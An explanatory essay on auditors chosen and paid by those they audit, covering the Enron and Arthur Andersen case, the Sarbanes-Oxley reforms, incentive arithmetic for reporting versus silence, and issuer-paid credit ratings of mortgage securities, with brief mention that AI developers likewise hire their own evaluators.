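# Auditors Chosen and Paid by Those They Audit: Enron, Credit Ratings and the Case of AI Developers

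## How an audited party comes to choose and pay its auditor

An audit is an examination by an outsider, who reports the result to people who lack the access, and usually the skill, to check for themselves. In a company audit, an accounting firm checks a company's financial statements and gives its opinion on whether the statements present the company's finances fairly. A credit rating is an agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In an evaluation of an AI system, an outside team tests a model and reports what it can do, or whether it behaves as its developer describes. Shareholders, bond buyers and the public rely on these findings.

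The party being examined (the auditee) usually chooses and pays the accounting firm or rating agency, and many AI developers do the same with their outside evaluators. This gives the examiner a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades over how strong that reason is. Much of the argument treats choosing and paying as a single issue, although a rule can change one without changing the other.

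### Five powers over an auditor

An audited party can have up to five powers over its auditor: to choose it, pay it, dismiss it, decide what it may see, and decide whether its findings may be published. A US company listed on a stock exchange has the first three. It cannot suppress the auditor's opinion, because the law requires it to file that opinion with its annual report, but it can look for a more agreeable auditor the following year. An AI developer has unusually strong control over access, because until it releases a model, outsiders can test only what it makes available to them.

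In *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, the economists Cole and Cooley model a market in which a bond issuer pays for its own rating. The arrangement is efficient if the issuer must disclose the rating. If disclosure is not required, what investors learn is systematically distorted and less informative. The harm in the model therefore comes from the issuer's control over publication and not from the payment itself, though this result has not been shown for any actual market.

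### Why the readers do not pay

The natural remedy, having readers pay for a report, is difficult because a published finding also helps people who paid nothing. In *How To Fix Wall Street*, the law professors Choi and Fisch (2003) described this problem for analysts who research shares. The first buyers of a report have every reason to pass it on as soon as they have traded. Even if they keep quiet, their trades move the share price, and the rest of the market learns from that. So the analyst has to charge a few early buyers a high price. One bond research service of the time sold only to institutions, at $18,000 a year. Small companies, whose shares interest few potential buyers of research, got little coverage.

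An audit has the same problem, because each investor wants one but would prefer that someone else paid for it. A company can solve this by paying for the audit itself, since every shareholder then bears the cost in proportion to their holding. Rating agencies similarly began charging bond issuers instead of investors in the 1970s, and the term "issuer-pays" comes from that market.

Managers control the company's money and, as Choi and Fisch put it, are more likely to fund examiners who favour them than examiners who restrain them. Choi and Fisch proposed a voucher scheme in which companies would supply the money and shareholders would direct it to the analysts and advisers they preferred. They thought it premature and impractical to replace the compulsory company audit this way, so the only auditing that vouchers could fund would be supplementary.

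### The securities acts of 1933 and 1934

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which governs the sale of new securities, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs companies whose securities already trade. Private accountants nearly lost the resulting audit work to the government. Fritz, writing for the SEC Historical Society, says early drafts of the 1933 bill called for an audit only where a company's filing looked doubtful. The Senate committee later considered having government employees do the audits.

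*The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978), a history written for a commission on auditors' duties and published by the accountants' own institute, credits one witness with much of the change of mind. Colonel Arthur Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, told the senators that 85 percent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits. He argued that private auditors knew the businesses and could do the job more cheaply, while the government would need more buildings in Washington to house its own auditors. When a senator asked who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience." Another senator, who had just been asking whether small companies could afford $75 a day, asked who paid the auditors. Carter answered that it would not cost the companies that much, the average being about $25, and the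 discussion stayed on rates.

Wiesen concludes that the hearings did not focus on independence at all, even though using federal auditors would have stopped companies from paying their auditors directly. The bill would have funded those auditors from registration fees. This amounts to a pooled fee, a levy paid into a common fund so that no auditee pays its own auditor. Wiesen doubts that the fees would have covered more than very limited audits. A regulator wrote in 1958 that the committee weighed the choice at length, and Fritz says much the same. The transcript supports Wiesen's view. Senators had to hear the 85 percent figure twice, and the chairman hurried Carter along after fewer than eight pages of testimony. In 1934 Robert Healy, chief counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, told the committee he would like accountants to report to stockholders instead of directors, and the chairman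 answered that they had enough to deal with already.

The 1933 and 1934 acts require, or allow the regulator to require, that independent accountants certify a company's financial statements (items 25 and 26 of Schedule A to the 1933 act; sections 12(b)(1)(J)–(K) and 13(a)(2) of the 1934 act). Neither act stopped companies from hiring their own accountants, and they seem to have kept that role more by default than by deliberate decision.

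That left the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to work out what "independent" could mean for a firm that its client hires and pays. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, adopted in November 2000, treats independence as an objective and unbiased state of mind. Because nobody can observe a state of mind directly, the rule also requires that a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. The ties that disqualify an auditor include some shareholdings in the client, some jobs and some kinds of consulting, but not payment by the client for the audit itself.

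The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, considers this absurd. POGO's *Accounting's Big Lie* says that the company chooses, pays and can fire its auditor, and proposes that the government at least stop using the word "independent" if nothing else changes. The official debate is still about auditors' other business relationships. In May 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that the commission would consider revising its independence rules over the next year. The Dig's *Auditor independence* reports that one of the pressures he listed was that the big audit firms now sign marketing alliances with the AI companies whose software they use in audits. He did not list the question of who should hire the auditor.

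### DeAngelo's argument

In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained in economic terms how a client gains influence over its auditor. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out the steps. A new auditor has to learn the company's systems, so the first year costs more than later ones. Firms bidding for the work know this, and competition pushes them to pass on the later savings in advance. The winner therefore charges less than the first year's work costs, a practice known as low-balling, and recovers the loss by charging more than its costs in later years.

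Suppose an audit costs $1.2m to carry out in the first year and $1m in each of the next four. A flat fee of $1.04m a year just covers the five years, ignoring interest. The auditor loses $160,000 in the first year and earns it back at $40,000 a year. DeAngelo calls this later surplus "client-specific quasi-rents". If the client leaves before the five years are up, the auditor never recovers the rest of its loss, which gives the client bargaining power.

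DeAngelo argued that auditors can have reason to resist a client's pressure. An auditor that covers up for one client risks losing the others if the truth comes out, so the future profit from those others works like a bond posted against bad behaviour. A large firm has more of this profit at stake than a small one and should therefore be harder to pressure. Simunic and Stein were not fully persuaded. They noted that nobody had yet demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, on which the mechanism depends. DeAngelo's second paper of the same year defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it. Simunic and Stein found the link between the amount of profit at stake and the probability of discovery very vague.

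### When silence pays

The reporting half reduces to a comparison simple enough for the back of an envelope. The formula is a simplification in DeAngelo's spirit and does not come from her papers. Suppose an auditor has found something seriously wrong. Let *d* be the added chance of losing the client if the auditor reports it, and *V* the future profit from that client. Let *p* be the chance that silence comes to light, and *L* the loss if it does, counting lawsuits, fines and the departure of other clients. Reporting costs the auditor *d* × *V* on average, and silence costs *p* × *L*. Silence pays when

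*d* × *V* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that *V* = $50m, *d* = 0.6, *p* = 0.05 and *L* = $300m. Reporting then costs the auditor $30m on average and silence costs $15m, so an auditor that weighs only these costs keeps quiet. Each of three reforms reverses this result by changing one number. Under assignment, someone other than the auditee chooses the auditor, and *d* falls to 0.05. Under rotation, the auditor must leave after a set number of years, and in its final year *V* falls to perhaps $10m, the value of the consulting work it still hopes to sell. With backchecks, a second party repeats part of the audit unannounced, and *p* rises to 0.2.

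| Situation | Cost of reporting (*d* × *V*) | Cost of silence (*p* × *L*) | Does silence pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and can dismiss | $30m | $15m | Yes |
| Assignment, *d* = 0.05 | $2.5m | $15m | No |
| Last year before rotation, *V* = $10m | $6m | $15m | No |
| Backchecks, *p* = 0.2 | $30m | $60m | No |

In the assignment row, the client may still pay the auditor. The $50m is still there, but the auditor now risks very little of it by being honest. By this arithmetic, most of the harm comes from the client's power to choose and dismiss the auditor, and payment matters mainly because it makes dismissal expensive for the auditor. That would change if the client could also set the fee, since cutting the fee works as a partial dismissal. Rotation helps only towards the end of the term, because an auditor with many years left still has nearly the full *V* at stake.

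The test also counts only one kind of error, the false clean finding, where an auditor reports that nothing is wrong when something is. If *p* and *L* are high enough, an auditor may start raising false alarms to be safe.

### The case for leaving things alone

Defenders of the arrangement say that *L* is very large. An audit firm sells credibility, and one exposed cover-up can cost it far more than any single client is worth. With the other figures unchanged, an *L* above $600m would keep the auditor in the example honest without any reform. Companies also gain from hiring an auditor whom investors believe, because it helps them raise money more cheaply. Simunic and Stein mention that companies with a satisfactory local auditor often move to a well-known national firm when they first sell shares to the public.

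Some evidence supports the defence. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study filed with the SEC, compared how auditors treat their larger and smaller clients. If fear of losing income drove auditors' reports, they should have been more lenient with larger clients. Among companies in possible distress, however, larger clients were more likely to receive a "going concern" report, a warning that the company may not survive. In a more general sample, larger clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting estimates that give managers room to adjust profits. The study attributes these results to auditors protecting their reputations. That is a fair reading, but the failure of a large client is also more visible and probably brings bigger lawsuits, so *p* and *L* rise along with *V*. The finding suggests that the right-hand side of the test grew faster with client size than the left-hand side, which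 may still be large.

Geng, Zhang and Zhou (2019) found signs that it is not. They used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which reduced competition among auditors by different amounts in different American cities. Clients paid more for bank loans where auditors faced more competition. A client with more audit firms to choose from can replace its auditor more easily, which raises *d*. Banks seem to have trusted these clients' accounts less. The effect was stronger where the client mattered more to its auditor, as the test would predict. But loan prices are indirect evidence, because they reflect what banks suspected, and the banks may have been wrong.

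*V* is hard to measure directly. Researchers often take an unusually high audit fee as a sign of extra profit. Moon (2018), in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?*, cites earlier work in which high fees persisted even after the client changed auditors. If the excess were one auditor's profit, it would probably end when that auditor left, so this finding suggests that some clients cost more to audit.

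*V* and *L* can also differ between the firm and the partner who signs the opinion. Robert Conway, a former audit partner whom POGO quotes, wrote that a partner's main source of job security is the "book of business", the list of clients the partner brings in. For a partner with one dominant client, *V* may be most of a career, while the other partners share the loss if the firm's name suffers. The partner can therefore have strong reasons not to report even when the firm as a whole has strong reasons to do so.

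This reasoning assumes that the auditor knows something is wrong and calculates what to do about it. Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School has argued that even the most honest auditors can lean towards the client without realising it, because so much of accounting is judgement, and psychologists have since tested the idea in the laboratory. An auditor who has sincerely come to share the client's view believes there is nothing to report, so *p* and *L* play no part in the decision.

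## Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, less than a month after admitting that its accounts had been wrong since 1997. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved those accounts every year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52m, of which $25m was for the audit and $27m was for non-audit services, meaning consulting, tax or other work that an audit firm sells to a company it audits.

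Congressional committees later published many of Andersen's internal e-mails and notes, which give some idea of whether its auditors knowingly gave way to the client or sincerely came to agree with it. The fullest account of the accounting itself is *Report of Investigation* by Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), who investigated for Enron's own board. They could not compel anyone to talk, several of the executives involved refused interviews, and they saw only some of Andersen's working papers. Andersen replied in *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002), printed by Accountancy Age, that the findings were "nothing more than a self-review". The objection has some force, since Winokur had been an Enron director throughout, but the restated figures are Enron's own.

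### The 3 percent rule

Many of the deals used a special purpose entity (SPE), a separate company that exists for a single transaction. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could leave an SPE's debts off its own balance sheet if an outside owner controlled the SPE, invested an amount equal to at least 3 percent of its assets, and kept that money at risk.

Suppose a company owns a pipeline worth $100m and wants to raise money from it without showing new debt. It sets up an SPE. An outside investor puts in $3m, a bank lends $97m, and the SPE uses the $100m to buy the pipeline. The company now has $100m in cash and reports no new borrowing. But suppose the company quietly gives $1.5m back to the investor as security. Then only $1.5m is really at risk, so the SPE fails the test and the whole $97m belongs on the company's balance sheet. The accounting for the $97m therefore depends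 on how much of the investor's $3m is really at risk, and on whether the auditor checks where that money came from.

Something close to this happened with Chewco, a partnership managed by an Enron employee, Michael Kopper. In November 1997 Chewco bought out a pension fund's stake in a joint venture with Enron for $383m, so it needed about $11.5m of outside equity. Barclays put up almost all of it, in a form that Enron treated as an investment. But the bank wanted $6.6m in cash as security, which the joint venture supplied, so less than $5m was at risk. It is also doubtful whether a partnership run by an Enron employee could meet the condition on outside control.

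Enron's correction in November 2001 covered Chewco and LJM1, a partnership that Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, created and ran. Powers and colleagues give the figures for each year, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Reduction as a share | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105m | $28m | 27% | $711m |
| 1998 | $703m | $133m | 19% | $561m |
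| 1999 | $893m | $248m | 28% | $685m |
| 2000 | $979m | $99m | 10% | $628m |

These figures leave out the Raptors, a group of SPEs that promised to cover losses on Enron's investments. Only Enron had a substantial stake in them, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. Powers and colleagues believe that such deals inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1bn between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001.

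### What Andersen knew

Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, testified to a House committee in December 2001 that Enron had not told its auditors about the Chewco security. If so, Andersen failed to discover the problem and never had to decide whether to report it. Berardino conceded that Andersen had misjudged another SPE, connected with LJM1.

Andersen's ignorance is a weaker explanation for the other evidence. Powers and colleagues found that Andersen had given extensive advice on structuring nearly all the deals. Enron's records show $5.7m in bills for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships alone, on top of the audit fees. An auditor that has sold advice on a deal must then judge its own work. Andersen's auditors had also proposed $51m of corrections to Enron's 1997 accounts. When Enron declined to make them, Andersen approved the accounts anyway, on the ground that the amount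 was immaterial. Enron reported a profit of $105m that year.

In February 1999, Andersen gave Enron's audit committee, the directors who oversaw the audit, a presentation that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2002) later published as an exhibit. David Duncan, the Andersen partner in charge of the Enron account, had written on it that many of Enron's accounting practices "push limits".

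Two years later, on 6 February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed the conflict of interest of Fastow, who was Enron's financial officer and also profited from partnerships that traded with it. According to documents that Fox News (2015) describes, they estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100m a year and concluded they could manage the risks. The partner who wrote up the meeting noted that the participants were not troubled by fees on this scale, as long as the nature of the work was not an issue.

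The partners weighed the value of the client against the danger of keeping it, much as in the comparison of *d* × *V* with *p* × *L*. But any firm deciding whether to keep a client weighs both, and nobody at the meeting is on record as proposing to hide anything. The partners seem to have thought the accounting was aggressive but defensible.

### How the pressure travelled inside the firm

Carl Bass worked in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's other auditors on difficult accounting questions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*, he sent a series of e-mails objecting to Enron's partnerships and SPEs, including the Raptors. He also questioned a $50m gain that Enron wanted to record on a video-on-demand venture with the rental chain Blockbuster. Andersen let the partners on an account overrule the group, so Duncan's team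 did not have to follow his advice.

Enron's executives complained about Carl Bass. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes the line "Client sees need to replace Carl" from an Andersen executive's handwritten notes. In March 2001, weeks after the partners decided to keep the account, Andersen took Bass off Enron questions. He had complained in an e-mail that the Enron team was telling the client who inside Andersen had raised objections. Enron therefore never had to threaten to dismiss the firm, because it could have one critic removed more easily and without public attention.

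Despite Bass's part in the story, the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy included him among the former Andersen staff it was pursuing over the Enron audits in November 2005 (*Texas Board Seeks Disciplinary Action Against Seven Accountants Involved in Enron Case*, 2005).

The firm could have survived losing Enron, since even $52m a year was roughly half of one percent of its worldwide revenue of about $9bn. For Duncan, though, the account was nearly a whole career, and it kept about a hundred people in Houston busy. Bass had a national job and no Enron income to protect, so he was better placed to object, but he had less authority.

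*Does Size Matter?* measured each client's size relative to the local audit office and found no sign of leniency towards larger clients. This is evidence against treating Andersen's Houston office as typical, but an average across hundreds of offices can still hide a few in which one client dominates.

### Shredding, conviction and reversal

Andersen collapsed because its staff shredded Enron documents, and no court ever ruled on whether the firm had been too close to its client. On 12 October 2001, four days before Enron announced its first large losses, Andersen lawyer Nancy Temple e-mailed a Houston partner a reminder of the firm's policy on keeping and destroying documents. The SEC wrote to Enron with questions on 17 October. On 23 October Duncan told his team to follow the policy, and they began shredding on a large scale, continuing until the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena. The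 firm did not tell its staff to preserve Enron documents until 9 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Memo Cites Objections*.

Berardino accused Duncan of "extremely poor judgment", and Duncan told investigators that he had simply followed the legal department's advice (Fox News, 2015). Duncan refused to answer questions at the subcommittee hearing published as *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2002).

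Prosecutors charged Andersen with corruptly persuading employees to destroy documents to keep them out of an official proceeding. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002. Several jurors said afterwards that the shredding had mattered less to them than Temple's suggested edits to a memo in which Duncan had recorded his doubts about an Enron press release. Many clients had left before the verdict, and Andersen stopped auditing listed companies at the end of August.

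In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen's people knew they were doing wrong, or that the shredding was linked to any particular proceeding they had in mind. The Court did not rule that the firm was innocent, but the government chose not to try it again.

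The Andersen partners who met in February 2001 had little reason to expect their firm's collapse, or to think that *L*, the loss from a cover-up that comes to light, could be so large. That June the SEC settled with Andersen over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that had overstated its profits by more than $1bn. Andersen paid a $7m penalty, equal to about seven weeks of fees from Enron. Lawsuits added to the cost, but the firm kept its business. If auditors judge *L* by what has happened to them before, the possibility of a catastrophic loss they have never suffered will not deter them.

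### Was Andersen different?

If Andersen was an unusually bad firm, the case is weak evidence of how auditors in general respond to being chosen and paid by clients. *Andersen's Tolerance Toward Aggressive Financial Reporting* (Vermeer, 2005) describes how writers in the press disagreed about whether the firm was an exception or the product of a problem throughout the profession.

Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, compared how often the clients of each large audit firm had to restate their accounts, using a sample of about 1,000 large listed companies from 1997 to 2001. After allowing for client size, region, year and industry, they found no significant difference between Andersen and its rivals. This makes it hard to blame a uniquely bad firm. It also suggests that Andersen, one of only five firms able to audit the largest companies, was not an especially poor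 auditor when prosecutors destroyed it.

However, a restatement happens only when someone finds the error, so the comparison misses errors that stayed hidden. It also averages across offices, and some evidence suggests that Houston was worse. Gopal Krishnan reported in 2005 that the profits of Andersen's Houston clients reflected publicly known bad news more slowly than those of other large firms' Houston clients. This finding fits a problem with one office and its dominant client better than a problem with the whole firm.

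The later careers of Andersen's staff also count against the idea that it employed unusually careless people. BYU Marriott's *BYU Study* describes a comparison of 199 former Andersen employees, now partners in the four remaining large firms, with 1,446 peers. Only 0.8 percent of the Andersen group's clients later restated their accounts, a lower rate than among the peers' clients. The researchers wondered whether the collapse had made these auditors more careful. The collapse may have had that effect, but rival firms probably also hired and promoted the best of Andersen's people.

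### Fees for other work

Much of the political reaction concerned the $27m. In the summer of 2002, the Congressional Research Service (2002) briefed Congress on rival reform bills and listed whether extensive consulting had compromised Andersen's independence as an important question. Researchers could study this for the first time because the SEC had just begun requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work. The first two well-known studies reached opposite conclusions.

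Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) examined 3,074 companies' disclosures from the first half of 2001. Companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditor were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, a common sign that managers have adjusted the figures. These companies also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of accounting estimates that a company's sales and assets do not explain.

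Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) studied 1,158 companies in financial distress to see whether the fees they paid their auditors affected which ones received a warning that they might not survive. Non-audit fees made no significant difference, and neither did audit fees or total fees. The researchers concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputations outweighed whatever they stood to gain from leniency.

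Both results can be true. A warning about survival is a public yes-or-no decision, and if the company fails without one, the auditor's mistake is obvious. A generous estimate can go unnoticed for years. Auditors may therefore resist pressure to withhold a warning but still accept generous estimates. The accruals result, however, has not held up well. Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew (2003) measured fees and accruals differently, adjusting for each company's performance, and found no systematic evidence that the fees compromised auditors.

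William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) studied restatements, which are better evidence of a bad audit than unusual accruals. They found no consistent link between restatements and fees for designing financial systems or for internal audit, two of the services that worried Congress most. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor restated less often, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business. Those that bought other, unclassified services restated more often.

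On this evidence, consulting fees are a weak explanation for bad audits in general. They may still have mattered at Enron, where they were very large and some paid for advice on deals that Andersen also audited. But without the $27m in consulting fees, Andersen would still have earned $25m a year for the audit, and Enron would still have had the power to choose its auditor.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

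Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a few weeks after the telecoms company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted an accounting fraud larger than Enron's. The act made each listed company's audit committee, whose members must be independent of management, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. It also banned auditors from selling their audit clients certain other services, including bookkeeping, financial system design, valuations and internal audit. Auditors may still sell these clients tax work if the committee approves it in advance.

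The act also ended the profession's self-regulation. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes auditing standards, punishes firms and inspects a selection of their audits. Inspectors visit a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. Listed companies fund the board through a levy, which resembles the pooled fee Congress considered in 1933 but pays for inspecting auditors rather than for the audits themselves.

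Section 404 of the act covers internal controls, a company's checks meant to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Managers must assess these controls each year, and under section 404(b) the auditor of a larger company must also give its own opinion on them. An "adverse" opinion means the auditor has found a serious weakness.

The company still pays its auditor, and people inside the company still choose the firm. Directors now make that choice instead of the managers whose work the auditor checks. The value of the change depends on how well the directors supervise those managers, as they are supposed to do. Enron also had an audit committee, chaired by a former dean of Stanford's business school, and in 1999 Andersen told the committee about risky accounting at the company.

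Inspections seem to change how auditors behave. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that auditors issued more adverse opinions after inspectors had identified more faults in their internal control audits. Inspections might have had no such effect, because auditors in interviews had tended to attribute inspectors' criticisms to differences of professional judgement.

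### What an adverse opinion costs the auditor

Since Sarbanes-Oxley, auditors have published thousands of opinions on internal controls, so researchers can study what happens to auditors who deliver bad news. A company that receives an adverse opinion often changes auditor. Cowle and Rowe (2022), in *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, studied the reaction of companies that had not received one and found that audit offices that issued more adverse opinions grew more slowly.

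Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses* gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered 885 local offices of 358 US audit firms over 13 years. When an office reported a serious weakness at one or more clients, its total fees grew on average about 8 percent less the next year than they otherwise would have, in addition to any fees it lost from the companies it had criticised. The slower growth is consistent with companies avoiding strict auditors, though offices that issue many adverse opinions may differ from others in ways the study could not measure.

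Cowle and Rowe's results suggest that some companies avoid auditors with a record of being strict, which complicates DeAngelo's argument that an auditor's other clients keep it honest. If so, having someone else assign the auditor would protect it from the company it has criticised, but not from being avoided by other companies that still choose their own auditors.

Individual partners also suffer for issuing adverse opinions. Bakke, Cowle and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?*, found that firms were significantly more likely to reassign a partner who had given any client an adverse opinion in the previous year. Those partners ended up with less prestigious clients who paid lower fees. Some of the moves may be innocent, as when a firm sends a fresh partner to a troubled company, but that would not explain the loss of fees and prestige.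 Carl Bass's removal may have been an extreme case of a fairly common practice.

### US rules in 2025 and 2026

American regulators are now loosening parts of the system that followed Enron. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the measure failed in the Senate. The SEC then replaced most of the board. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, and EY is one of the four largest firms. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that this turnover is normal when an administration changes.

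Under Logothetis the board has rewritten QC 1000, its standard for how audit firms must check the quality of their own work. In June it proposed changes that would exempt many small firms from the standard and no longer require the largest firms to have someone from outside take part in overseeing their quality control (Gibson Dunn, *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026*, 2026). The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, 2026).

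Since July the board has also usually kept the audited company's name out of settlements with auditors, unless the company's problems are already public. In August it planned to close its investor advocate's office, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). Logothetis also intends to redesign inspections around each firm's quality control system. In *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026), a webinar run by the Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' trade body, the SEC's chief accountant, Hohl, said the new approach could be tougher on the firms.

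Supporters of reform argue that the old inspections checked the wrong things. A former member of the board, whose article Gibson Dunn summarises, points out that inspectors reported more deficiencies over the past decade while companies restated their accounts much less often. She thinks this shows that inspectors were preoccupied with paperwork. It could equally mean that inspections worked, or that companies and auditors became slower to admit errors. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Logothetis in May asking for stronger inspections and enforcement, with particular attention to private equity firms that buy stakes in audit firms.

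The largest change concerns section 404(b), which requires an auditor's opinion on internal controls. In May 2026 the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) proposed exempting most listed companies from this requirement. The SEC estimates, as quoted in the National Law Review, that the exemption would cover 80.8 percent of domestic listed companies but only 6.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares. A company of Enron's size would still need the opinion.

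The SEC argues that the requirement burdens small companies most and may discourage some from listing. It also accepts that auditors sometimes find weaknesses that managers have missed or played down. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a comment letter that Congress meant such relief as temporary help for new companies, whereas the SEC would make it the norm. The proposal would spare auditors of exempt companies the commercial penalty that Cowle and Rowe found, but only because those auditors would no longer issue the warnings that lead to it.

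The SEC has not yet proposed any change to its own auditor independence rules. Hohl plans to update the staff's guidance first, then work with the PCAOB on its older rules, and only then consider the SEC's. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reports that in May he suggested the PCAOB could do without separate rules. He denies wanting to weaken independence. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) quotes him on an audit committee chair's complaint that the existing restrictions left the company with no choice of auditor. Only four firms are large enough to audit most multinationals, so a company that buys consulting from the three that don't audit it may be unable to change auditors. Hohl expects no proposed rule before 2027.

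## Credit ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

Credit rating is even more concentrated than auditing. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the report of a two-year inquiry by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that ended in April 2011, reports that by some accounts three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue about 98 percent of all ratings. Before the financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to trillions of dollars of securities backed by home loans. In July 2007 Moody's and S&P suddenly began downgrading these securities, and most of those rated AAA were eventually downgraded to "junk".

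The issuers of mortgage securities paid for the ratings, much as companies pay for audits. Issuers could also see a rating and drop it before any investor saw it, which US listed companies cannot do with an audit.

### How a pool of mortgages became AAA bonds

A rating places a bond on a scale from AAA downward. AAA, AA, A and BBB are the "investment grades", and BB and below are the speculative or junk grades. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into three, and raters call each step a notch.

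To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank sells several thousand home loans to a separate company, which pays for them by selling bonds. The bonds come in layers called tranches, and losses reach the lowest layer first. Suppose the loans are worth $100m and the company issues $80m of senior bonds, $15m of middle bonds and $5m of junior bonds. If defaults cost the pool $10m, the junior bondholders lose everything, the middle ones lose a third of their money and the senior ones lose nothing. Losses would have to pass $20m before the senior bondholders lost any money, so a rating agency might rate the senior bonds AAA even if many of the borrowers are poor risks.

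A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process with bonds or company loans in place of mortgages. Many CDOs bought lower-rated tranches of mortgage securities and turned most of their value into new AAA bonds. How safe the new bonds are depends on how often the underlying bonds fail together. For example, a CDO might hold two $1 bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of paying nothing, and issue a junior and a senior tranche of $1 each. The senior tranche loses money only if both bonds fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 1 percent. If the bonds always fail together, it is 10 percent, and the senior tranche is no safer than either bond. With a correlation of *r* between the failures, the chance is 0.01 + 0.09*r*. An analyst who puts *r* at 0.1 gets 1.9 percent, and one who puts it at 0.3 gets 3.7 percent. Before 2007 there was little experience of a nationwide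 fall in house prices to show which was right.

The AAA rating also mattered legally, because rules restricted many banks, insurance companies, pension funds and money market funds to bonds rated AAA or investment grade. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations lists these rules among the pressures for inflated ratings. A fund manager who needs an AAA rating to satisfy a regulator and wants a higher return than government bonds offer has little reason to complain that the rating is too generous.

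### From investor-pays to issuer-pays

Investors paid for Moody's and S&P's ratings until Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in July 1974. Nobody has a definitive explanation for the change, but *How do the rating agencies earn their living?*, a question-and-answer guide posted on a retirement forum, offers two plausible guesses. One is that photocopiers had become common, so one subscriber could copy the ratings manual for others, the same free-rider problem that Choi and Fisch described for share research. The other is that the agencies noticed that issuers needed ratings to reach regulated buyers and would pay for them.

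In 1975 the SEC began designating the agencies whose ratings it recognised. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in an early version of *The Credit Ratings Game*, report that seven firms had this status at first, that mergers cut the number to three, and that for years the SEC refused to admit others.

Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds paid for ratings but had little say over who produced them, because the two ratings in that market always came from Moody's and S&P. Issuers of mortgage securities could use any two of the three agencies, and sometimes used only one. They also usually paid the full fee only if they used the rating. Adam Lashinsky of Fortune wrote in October 2007 that when he raised this conflict of interest with people in the bond business, they told him it had always worked that way. They were right about issuers paying for ratings, but the freedom to choose among three agencies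 was largely a feature of the newer market for mortgage securities.

### Shopping among honest raters

An issuer can get an inflated rating through catering, where an agency loosens its standard to win the deal, or through shopping, where every agency gives its honest opinion and the issuer publishes the most favourable one.

Suppose a bond deserves an A and three agencies rate it independently. Each agency is right on average, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one notch. One might rate the bond A−, another A and the third A+, and the issuer publishes the A+. The highest of three such errors averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85 notches, so published ratings will be too high by that amount on average, even though no agency is biased.

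| Agencies the issuer consults | Average inflation if errors have a standard deviation of one notch | Average inflation if it is two notches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.69 |

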